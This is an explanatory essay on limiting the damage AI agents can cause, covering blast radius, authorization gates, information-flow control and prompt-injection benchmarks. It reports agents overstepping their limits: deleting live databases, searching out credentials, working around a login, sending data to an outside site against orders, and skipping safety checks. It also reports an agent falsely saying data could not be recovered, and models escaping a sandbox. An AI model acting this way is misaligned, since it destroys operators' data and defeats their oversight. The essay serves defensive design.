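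Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who served as safety lead and could change any file. The experiments covered only Claude models, so other models may need a different remedy.

The weak results for review need not contradict the success of Huang's inspector, because the two had different problems to find. The inspector looked for an error in one agent's work, whereas the sepsis program could miss patients even if each of its parts was correct.

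### When to add a second model

For the support company, a second model is most useful for catching ordinary mistakes, such as a refund for the wrong order. The company should test both models on its own past cases and count how many bad refunds both approve. If the models disagree, the software can send the case to staff.

Requiring both models to approve a refund can't let through more fraud than the better model would alone, but it delays more honest customers. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of genuine refunds, the pair will delay between 5% and 10% of them.

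Voting is much weaker against planted text. Suppose five copies of the agent read every email and vote on what to do, and a malicious email has a 0.5% chance of fooling any one copy. If the copies failed independently, an email would fool a majority about once in 800,000 attempts. If every email that fooled one copy fooled them all, an email would succeed once in 200 attempts. Copies of one model are probably much closer to the second figure. Using different models should help somewhat, but in the human competition described earlier, one family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models.

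Keeping the planted text away from the second model would help more. The agent could fill in a form with only an order number and an amount, and software could add the delivery status from the company's own records. The second model would then receive a refund request for a parcel that arrived last week, whatever the email claimed. The form needs to exclude free text, because a hijacked agent could use it to pass along the attacker's instructions. With so little information, the second model cannot judge whether a customer's explanation is convincing, and ordinary software could make many of the remaining checks.

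## What blast radius means and how to work it out

Extra checks make a bad refund less likely, but how much the support company could lose if bad refunds get through anyway depends on the agent's *blast radius*, a term AI engineers took from cloud computing. Operators of large cloud services divide them to limit the damage from a faulty update or hostile customer, which could otherwise disrupt everyone on the same servers.

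### Cells and shuffled servers

The Amazon Web Services guide *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares the method to dividing a ship's hull into watertight compartments so that a breach floods only one. A *cell* is a complete copy of a service that handles some of the customers and shares no data with other cells. If 100 requests are split evenly among ten cells and one cell fails, the other 90 requests go through as usual. Engineers can also update one cell at a time, so a bad update reaches few customers.

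*Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes an extreme way to limit blast radius. Amazon's disk storage service keeps copies of customers' data, and when the network between two copies breaks, a system called Physalia determines which copy is in charge. If Physalia were one large database, its failure could affect every disk, so Amazon built it as many small cells, each serving a few clients.

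Cells can also overlap. Suppose eight servers handle all customers, and one customer sends a request that crashes any server that receives it. If every server accepts every request, the crash can spread from one server to the next until nobody has service. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* compares two remedies. With four fixed pairs of servers, the bad customer takes down one pair, which serves a quarter of all customers. With *shuffle sharding*, each customer gets one of all the possible pairs, and eight servers make

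8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs.

Only customers assigned exactly the same pair lose both servers. If customers are spread evenly across the pairs, this affects 1 in 28 of them, or about 3.6%.

The other customers are not all untouched, though. Of the 28 pairs, 12 share one server with the bad customer's pair and 15 share none. About 43% of customers therefore lose one of their two servers, and they keep their service only if their software tries the other one. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* makes such retries a condition of the method. (That post gives the result as 1 in 56 because it counts each pair twice.)

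As servers are added, the chance that two customers are assigned the same set falls quickly. Route 53, the Amazon service that directs web addresses to computers, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for Amazon to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

These figures assume one bad customer. An attacker with four accounts on four pairs that don't overlap could crash all eight servers. This matters for the support company because anyone can write to it from as many addresses as they like.

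### Reach, rate, reversibility and time to stop

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an agent's blast radius as everything that a single error or takeover can affect before a person or a separate system has to authorize the next step. The support agent's credential opens all 10,000 customer records without further approval, so all of them are within its blast radius. A $500 refund is outside it if a staff member has to approve any refund above $200.

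The approval step limits the blast radius only if reviewers actually consider each request. Jarmak warns that reviewers who see a stream of nearly identical requests learn to approve them by reflex. If staff approve every refund they see, the blast radius still includes the $500 refund.

It helps to split the blast radius into four parts:

- **Reach** is the set of records, accounts and services that the agent can affect.
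- **Rate** is how fast it can affect them.
- **Reversibility** is how much of the damage someone can undo, and how long that takes.
- **Time to stop** is how long people or software need to notice the problem and cut the agent off.

If *N* targets are within reach, the agent can affect *r* of them per second, and stopping it takes *t* seconds, it can affect at most

min(*N*, *r* × *t*)

of them. At one lookup per second, a hijacked support agent reads 600 records in ten minutes. At 20 per second, it reads all 10,000 with time to spare. What the company finally loses depends on how much of this it can reverse. It may be able to recover a payment, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.

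Rates can be far higher than people expect. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's allegation against the coding agent Claude Code, and its headline figures imply about 466 files per second. A person who needs ten minutes to react would be too late to limit that damage. Time to stop can also be much longer than ten minutes, because it includes the time before anyone notices. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into other organizations' live systems, and one went undetected for months.

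### What blast radius does not measure

Blast radius is separate from likelihood. A model that resists more injections makes a compromise rarer, but a compromised agent can still do just as much damage. Suppose one company has a 1% chance per year of losing $120,000 and another has a 30% chance of losing $4,000. Both lose $1,200 per year on average, but a small firm might survive losing $4,000 and not $120,000.

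*Attack surface* means the places where an attacker can try to get in. If the support company accepted email only from verified customers, its attack surface would shrink but its blast radius would stay the same. Lowering the refund limit would reduce the blast radius without changing the attack surface.

In research on image classifiers and similar models, "radius" has another meaning. A classifier's *certified radius* around an input is a distance within which no change to that input can alter the classifier's answer. For a photograph, the distance might be the total change in pixel values. A larger certified radius is better, unlike a larger blast radius. The two are also independent. A spam filter might provably withstand small changes to an email, but if a completely different malicious email gets past it, the agent behind the filter can still read 10,000 records.

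### Why a permission list understates reach

An agent's list of permissions leaves out much of its reach, partly because other programs may act for the agent.

In 1988, Norm Hardy named this the *confused deputy* problem. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write usage statistics in a directory that also held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

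A hijacked agent is a confused deputy because it uses the company's credentials to follow instructions in a stranger's email. It may also get other systems to misuse their permissions on its behalf. Suppose the support agent has no permission to change delivery addresses, but the warehouse software accepts any request from the support account. The agent can redirect parcels by emailing a request, though its permission list doesn't show this. Jarmak gives a similar example, in which an agent that can't delete a backup directly might edit the access policy or ask an unrestricted helper service to delete it.

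One permission can also have both harmless and harmful uses. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that an agent with permission to read email can summarize meeting notes or collect password-reset links. With those links, it might take over every account whose password can be reset by email.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent that runs another program and deletes the system's root data only if that program eventually stops. Predicting whether the agent will delete the data requires knowing whether the other program stops, and no method can determine that for every program. This is a good reason to base a blast radius on what the agent's credentials allow, which can still be worked out, rather than on predictions of what the agent will do. If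 the credentials don't allow it to delete the root data, any attempt to do so will fail.

Permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as with the agent described earlier that could read confidential documents and send external email. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists such combinations among the reasons that approving actions one at a time isn't enough. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a manager who approves each permission separately has considered very few of the ways to use them.

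Finally, agents find credentials while they work. In the Cornell tests, one agent printed the researchers' own OpenAI key while looking for something else. A better method than reading the permission list is to follow the connections:

1. List every credential, tool and network connection that the agent starts with.
2. For each one, list what the agent can read, change or ask another service to do.
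3. If this gives the agent another credential, or the help of a service with its own authority, add that to the first list.
4. Repeat until there is nothing new to add.

People can miss connections, so Jarmak recommends trying a forbidden action with the agent's own credential and checking that the system refuses it. The test needs repeating whenever roles or tools change.

Even a careful list gives only a minimum blast radius, because it includes only the routes that somebody knows about. TechTarget reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The models reportedly escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, which no inventory of permissions would have included.

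### The support agent's blast radius

Suppose an attacker hijacks the support agent and makes it issue one $200 refund per second. Staff need ten minutes to stop it. The table shows the largest loss under four set-ups.

| Set-up | Refunds paid in ten minutes | Customer records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 600 × $200 = $120,000 | 10,000 |
| At most 20 refunds an hour | 20 × $200 = $4,000 | 10,000 |
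| The same cap, and a credential that opens only the record for the current ticket | $4,000 | 1 |
| 50 copies of the agent, each with its own cap and credential | 50 × $4,000 = $200,000 | 50 |

The refund cap does nothing to protect the records, and the narrower credential does nothing to protect the money, so the company needs both.

The cap also makes slow detection less costly. If nobody notices an overnight attack for eight hours, the original agent could pay out $5.76 million, assuming the company has that much, while the capped agent could pay out $32,000.

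The way the software counts refunds can double these figures. If it resets its count at the start of each hour, an attack that begins at 1:55 can use up one hour's allowance before 2:00 and the next hour's just after, for a total of $8,000 in ten minutes. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes instead would prevent this.

The limit of one record is per ticket. If the company identifies customers only by email address, an attacker could forge 100 customers' addresses, open 100 tickets and get the agent to read 100 records. The limit would then slow the agent's access to customer records without capping how many it could reach.

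In the last row, each copy obeys its cap, but the company loses more than it would have lost to one agent with no cap. All 50 copies run the same model, so an email that fools one will probably fool many others. Assigning each customer to one copy, as in a cell, would contain a fault that a single customer causes, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from sending 50 emails.

A limit on each agent therefore doesn't limit the total. The $2,000 daily total from the earlier example would work for any number of copies if all their refunds counted toward it. But an attacker who used up the $2,000 by nine in the morning would also block honest customers' automatic refunds for the rest of the day. The company would need staff to handle those refunds, and it should set the total somewhat above what honest customers normally need.

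### Deletions and the backups within reach

A backup is useful only if the accident that destroys the original can't destroy the backup too. A *failure domain* is everything that one fault can take down. Several accidents with AI agents show that it can be hard to tell where a failure domain ends.

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had told the agent to stop making changes, and says it gave eleven warnings in capital letters. But the platform used a single database for both development and live data, so the warnings did not remove the agent's ability to delete live records.

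The agent then told SaaStr that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a way to return an app, including its database, to an earlier state. An agent's report is therefore poor evidence of whether its actions can be undone. Replit responded by giving apps separate databases for development and live use, which reduces an agent's reach even if it ignores every warning.

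On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted live data at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

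Crane blames Railway for offering only tokens with full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete the live database, which is the fact that matters most for the blast radius.

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

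Jarmak writes that the backups in a nine-second deletion that spring could not be recovered. Early reports of the PocketOS case suggested the same, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters but doesn't say outright that the data came from them. Crane evidently didn't know of any recent copy he could count on. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars. The rental businesses had spent a Saturday without the data before Railway recovered it.

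In a third case, an AI agent wiped the live systems of the course site DataTalks.Club without searching for credentials. The engineer Alexey Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Fortune (2026) traces the cause to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish live systems from duplicates that were safe to remove. According to Grigorev's post, quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, the deletion took 2.5 years of homework and projects, along with the automatic snapshots. He eventually got the database restored.

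In November 2026, law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that he recovered the files because Dropbox, the storage service he used, kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

A distant backup can still be in the same failure domain as the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a non-AI case in which Google deleted a $124 billion fund's cloud systems. Copying data between regions didn't help, but the fund also had a backup with another company.

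Under Jarmak's rule, which covers all of these cases, no credential available to an agent should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten the time the company keeps them. If the agent needs to see when the last backup ran, a read-only credential is enough. The support company could therefore keep its backups under a separate account that neither the agent nor its everyday administrators can use. It could also practice restoring them.

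These incidents can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen, because people publicize dramatic losses and rarely report the days when nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but that count can't be converted to a rate without the number of agents in use. Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for these containment practices consists of incident reports and individual organizations' accounts, with no controlled comparison. The case for separate backups rests on logic instead, since an agent can't delete what its credentials don't reach.

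### How much authority companies give agents

Many companies seem to be extending their agents' authority faster than they measure it. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, published on the news site Help Net Security, Zorz (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change live systems, or run a security investigation, without anyone checking its work.

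These figures are percentages of organizations, so they don't show how many records or dollars a typical agent can reach. The 70% could include both companies that stopped approving calendar invitations and companies that stopped approving payments.

While 84% of respondents claimed they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. After an incident, the rest would have trouble working out which records an agent had read, and might have to assume it had read everything it could reach.

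Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that companies find it hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt useful work. He said they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely get to that point.

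## Limits enforced outside the model

Giving an agent broad access and restricting it later reverses the order that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Under their principle of *least privilege*, every program and user has only the privileges that the job requires. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses every request that no rule permits, so a forgotten rule causes a refusal that users soon complain about. If a system instead permits everything that isn't specifically prohibited, a forgotten rule leaves a security hole that may stay open until an attacker finds it.

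The support agent needs to do only three things: read the record of the customer who wrote in, reply to that customer, and refund one of their orders. A list of everything it must not do would never be complete.

### Why a prompt sets no limit

Telling the agent to keep to this list wouldn't guarantee that it does, because other text in its context, including emails from strangers, also affects what it does. Jarmak points out that a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

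A restriction on a model is a limit, rather than a request, if the most harmful tool call the model can propose would still fail. Setting a limit requires an *authorization gate*, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. Prompt instructions are still worth writing because they make harmful proposals rarer.

A valid credential isn't a sufficient check, because it may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is allowed to take there (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

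### Restricting what an agent can do

A *sandbox* is a closed environment for running an agent's code, with its own files and only the network connections that the operator permits. Huang and Zhou recommend several nested barriers, including a sandbox around the process, isolated files, a restricted network, rate limits and spending caps. Tighter containment also limits what the agent can do, and the operator has to leave open any connection the job needs. The support agent has to reach the mail server, and if it is hijacked, it can use the same connection to send out a customer's record.

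Credentials can be limited in what they open and how long they last. If a stolen token opened every record for one hour, an attacker making one lookup per second could read 3,600 records before it expired. A token that opens only the current ticket's record exposes one record, however long it lasts. Expiry still helps, because an attacker who finds an expired token in an old log can't use it.

Spending and rate budgets, like the refund caps, limit actions that the agent is entitled to take. Muruaga also sets budgets for irreversible effects, computing costs and the number of times agents can delegate. The software that keeps the count has to be out of the agent's reach, or a hijacked agent could reset the count.

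Some actions are too dangerous to get wrong even once. Huang and Zhou propose sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software would then block the most dangerous actions, allow the low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person for approval. Each approval should cover one exact action, since an agent might otherwise get approval for a $20 refund and use it for a $200 one. In Muruaga's design, an approval works only once, and only for an action whose type, target and details match a cryptographic fingerprint.

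An agent can also work without write access. *ESAA* (Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents read a prepared view of a project and propose changes in a fixed format. An ordinary program checks each proposal, logs it and writes the files. Santos Filho tried this on a small website with nine tasks and on a clinical dashboard, where the agents had finished 31 of 50 tasks. The program rejected no proposals in either project, so the agents could evidently keep to the format, but neither project showed the program blocking a bad proposal. Read access also needs limits, because an agent that can't change a record may still show it to the wrong person.

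### The Agentic Principal Chain

Most of these measures judge one action at a time. Muruaga's design, the Agentic Principal Chain, adds rules about combinations of actions and carries every limit over when one agent delegates to another. A *principal* is anyone or anything that acts under its own identity, such as the person who starts a task, the main agent or a sub-agent. Software outside the models keeps a signed record of what each principal may do, along with a history of the session. Every tool call passes through a gateway, which allows it only if six conditions hold:

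1. The caller has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action is within the caller's scope and budgets, and does not complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and the current version of the rules.
4. A high-impact action has a valid approval.
5. The log is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the task that someone declared at the start.

The gateway fails closed, so missing information leads to a refusal.

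A scope has four parts, *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources the principal may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the combinations of action types that it must not complete. When a principal delegates, software combines its scope with the standard scope for the new role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

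The sub-agent may do only what both scopes permit, and it has to obey the prohibitions in both.

Suppose the support agent passes a question about a late parcel to a sub-agent that checks orders.

| Part of the scope | Support agent | Order checker's standard role | What the order checker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | This customer's record and orders, mail server, payment service | All orders, mail server, warehouse database | This customer's orders, mail server |
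| Action types | Read personal details, read orders, reply to the customer, email another address, refund | Read orders, email another address, change an order | Read orders, email another address |
| Data classes | Personal, commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| Forbidden combinations | Read personal details and email another address | Email another address and change an order | Both |

The order checker can't use the warehouse database or change an order, because the support agent has no such authority to pass on.

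The choice of action types matters. If a single type called "send email" covered both replying to the customer and emailing another address, forbidding it after the agent had read personal details would stop the agent from replying to any customer whose record it had opened.

### Why the blast radius never grows along the chain

Each resource has a score between 0 and 1. It reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard the damage is to reverse, and how sensitive the data are. Each principal has a budget ceiling *b*, and the software records how much of the budget the chain has used so far, *u*. The blast radius of the principal at position *i* is the set of resources that are within its scope and that its remaining budget covers:

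BRᵢ = {*r* in *R*ᵢ : score(*r*) ≤ *b*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ}.

Muruaga's first theorem is that BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁ at every delegation, which means a sub-agent can never reach a resource that its parent agent could not reach.

Delegation can remove resources from the scope but not add them, so *R*ᵢ ⊆ *R*ᵢ₋₁. It can lower the ceiling but not raise it, and everything the chain has already used counts against the sub-agent's budget, so its remaining budget can't exceed its parent's. Any resource that passes both tests for the sub-agent therefore passes them for the parent.

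Suppose the support agent has a ceiling of 2.0 and opens a customer record, which scores 0.72 in Muruaga's illustrative table. It has 1.28 left. By default, the ceiling falls to 70% at each delegation, so if the support agent delegates to an order checker, the order checker's ceiling is 1.4. The 0.72 already used counts against that, leaving 0.68. If the order history scores 0.40, the order checker can read it, but it can't send an outside email, which scores 0.78. The order checker must inherit the 0.72 because it would otherwise have 1.4 left, more than its parent.

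The theorem compares each agent with its parent and does not account for what five sub-agents could do together. It allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step, so a company that gives every role full scope and never lowers the ceiling gains nothing from the theorem. It also covers only authority that passes through the gateway. If the warehouse accepts emailed requests from the support account, an email can have effects that no score reflects.

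### Why forbidden combinations cannot occur

The second theorem concerns outcomes that the company wants to rule out, such as sending personal data to a stranger. Suppose each of these outcomes requires at least two types of action, and *X* contains at least one necessary pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of actions allowed by the gateway can produce any of them. An agent would have to complete a forbidden pair, and the gateway would refuse the second action because the first would already be in the session's history.

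Suppose the company raises the budget so the order checker can send outside email. The support agent reads the customer's personal details and starts the order checker, and a planted instruction then makes the order checker try to email a stranger. The gateway finds the earlier read in the session's history and blocks the email, so splitting the theft between two agents doesn't help the attacker.

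The gateway would also refuse a legitimate email to the delivery company. To allow such emails, the company could add an action type for emailing the delivery company, with software filling in the address.

This guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The table must list every dangerous pair, and the theorem doesn't help find missing ones. The table above omits "read orders and email another address", so a hijacked order checker could send a customer's order history to a stranger without breaking any rule. The gateway must also handle requests one at a time; otherwise, two sub-agents could each complete half of a pair at the same moment.

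The design allows a forbidden pair of actions for a session if the task declared at the start explicitly authorizes both. A company that declares the task as "read records and email anyone" therefore removes its own protection.

Some thefts avoid every forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying a record into a file and then sending the file to a colleague's account. Muruaga therefore also allows rules against longer sequences, and a declared task can't lift those rules.

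### What the tests found

InjecAgent is a public benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. Muruaga ran it without a live model, by checking whether the gateway would allow the attacker's tool call after the actions already in the session. The gateway blocked all 544 cases of data theft. It let through 60.4% of the 510 cases of direct harm, because a single permitted action was enough to cause the harm. For the support agent, such an action could be an undeserved $200 refund.

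Leaving one pair out of the rules raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. In a second benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were mislabeled "write" instead of "send externally".

A harder test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To simulate a completely hijacked model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. The gateway cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the area, to 0% in all four areas. It cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as adding a false calendar entry, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, and the other four exploited a missing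 pair.

The limits also made the agent less useful. Across 949 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person granted the approvals. With approvals refused, the rate fell by 18.8 points in banking but only 4.0 in travel.

Muruaga wrote the rules for each benchmark and designed the 23 tests against an attacker who knows the system, so an outside team might find more weaknesses. One known weakness is that the history covers only a single session, so an attacker could make the agent read data in one session and send it in another. If the support agent keeps notes between tickets, one malicious email could make it save a customer's address in the notes, and a second could make it send the address out.

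### Following the data instead

Muruaga's gateway can detect that an agent read something and later sent a message, but not whether the message contains what the agent read. Systems based on *information-flow control* track the data itself.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. It derives the agent's plan from the user's trusted request, so text the agent reads later can't change which steps it takes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Progent* that developers have to change an agent's internal architecture to use CaMeL, and that doing so makes the agent somewhat less useful.

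Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a related design, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It labels each piece of data by whether its source is trustworthy and who may see it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can read the text and answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for planted instructions. The gate checks the labels before each consequential action.

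In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no gate. With the gate on, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, but FIDES completed a larger share of tasks when there was no attack.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no gate | Ordinary agent with gate | FIDES with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
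| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in three areas and did worse in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller today. Some of it will remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the gate is meant to prevent.

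Progent doesn't track data. It checks the details of each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Allowing a new call could help an attacker, so ordinary software compares the calls that the old rules *P* and the new rules *P′* allow. If

allowed(*P′*) ⊆ allowed(*P*),

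the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the rules, the agent can't gain a new power without someone approving it.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the experiment approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions. Because Progent checks the details of each call, it could require every refund to go back to the card that paid for the order, which would close a gap left by Muruaga's broad action types. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs, or one that only changes what the agent tells its user.

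Muruaga compared an earlier version of Progent with the Agentic Principal Chain, using hand-written rules for both. No attacks succeeded against either system, and the two systems completed similar shares of tasks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The support agent has all three. To comply, the company could have staff check each message and refund, which would work much like the drafts-only mode.

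The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but Meta reports no tests of it and acknowledges that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent deleted PocketOS's data without any hostile input. The rule also treats access to one customer record the same as access to 10,000.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, so it needs access to live services. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal describe four incidents that changed the agent's design, none of which involved an attacker.

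In an early test, the agent's token for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of the program controlling it, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft responded by moving the agent's tools and the code it writes into a small virtual machine, separate from the control program. Tools in the virtual machine receive a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential that works for one call, one destination and one operation.

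In another test, the agent lacked a tool for reading images, so it uploaded a screenshot to a free text-recognition website. The prompt prohibited this, but the network didn't block it. The network now blocks connections that Microsoft hasn't approved.

In the third incident, a customer had left a password in its code, and the agent repeated the password in its investigation report. The agent also stored the password in its memory, alongside a reminder not to use it. Separating the machines doesn't prevent this, because the password arrived as ordinary data. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets before they reach the model.

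The last incident is the hardest to prevent. The agent was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled one in its memory where shutting down had been safe. It had the right credential and used a valid route. A gate that failed closed when a check was missing would have prevented the shutdown.

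Mehta and Agarwal write that the agent now reads freely, needs human approval for every change, and can't delete anything. Microsoft's security overview, however, describes an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes with its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, even an agent set up as a "Reader" can close alerts and change monitoring settings. An attacker who controlled the agent could use these permissions to hide other activity.

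Microsoft has also found ways around its own limits. The software blocked an action in one tool but still allowed it through another, and an outside tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had connected it. The engineers say they have closed both gaps. They don't report how many harmful actions the limits have stopped, so their account is good evidence of how such systems fail, but not of how well the new design works.

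### Broad jobs and tired reviewers

A serious objection to these limits is that useful agents need broad authority. An agent investigating a fault can't know in advance which logs it will need, and the losses on AgentDojo suggest that agents become less useful when limits are too tight. Companies could keep the authority broad and have people approve risky actions, but people often approve requests without reading them.

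*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. Without it, users had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect growing trust less than fatigue and pressure to deliver. *Always allow* buttons reduce the fatigue, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that they silently widen the agent's permissions.

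More approval prompts can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has already approved 300 routine ones when a malicious request arrives. The second reviewer nominally provides more oversight but is more likely to miss the attack.

Even fresh reviewers miss many unsafe requests when the prompt contains little information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when shown a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when shown a statement of the consequences, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The difference between the last two could be chance.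 People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Real reviewers see far fewer attacks than these volunteers did, and may be less alert.

The best reply to the objection is that authority can be broad over time and still narrow at each moment. The support agent may open all 10,000 records over a year, but it needs only one for any given ticket. Azure SRE Agent, at its "Reader" level, can similarly ask an administrator to authorize a change, use that person's permissions for one operation, and then return to its own. Progent's result also supports this, since its rules changed as the work progressed and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

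Someone still has to choose the narrow rules, and asking users to do it can backfire. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants reviewed each action separately, while others first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the overreaching actions, by 20.1 percentage points. Participants in that group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

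Narrow authority works best when software can use trusted information to determine what access the next step needs. The support company can do this because the ticket identifies the customer. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault needs to read more widely, so it makes more sense to tightly limit what it can change or send.

The company can then require approval only for the few actions that warrant it. If the agent takes three actions on each of 120 emails an hour, reviewing every action means 360 decisions. At 16 seconds each, that is 96 minutes of work every hour. If only refunds need approval and 12 of the emails lead to one, a reviewer could spend 33 seconds on each refund and finish in under seven minutes. If reviewers still approved a quarter of the bad refunds, the refund cap would limit the losses.

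## Whether the lessons of critical systems carry over to AI

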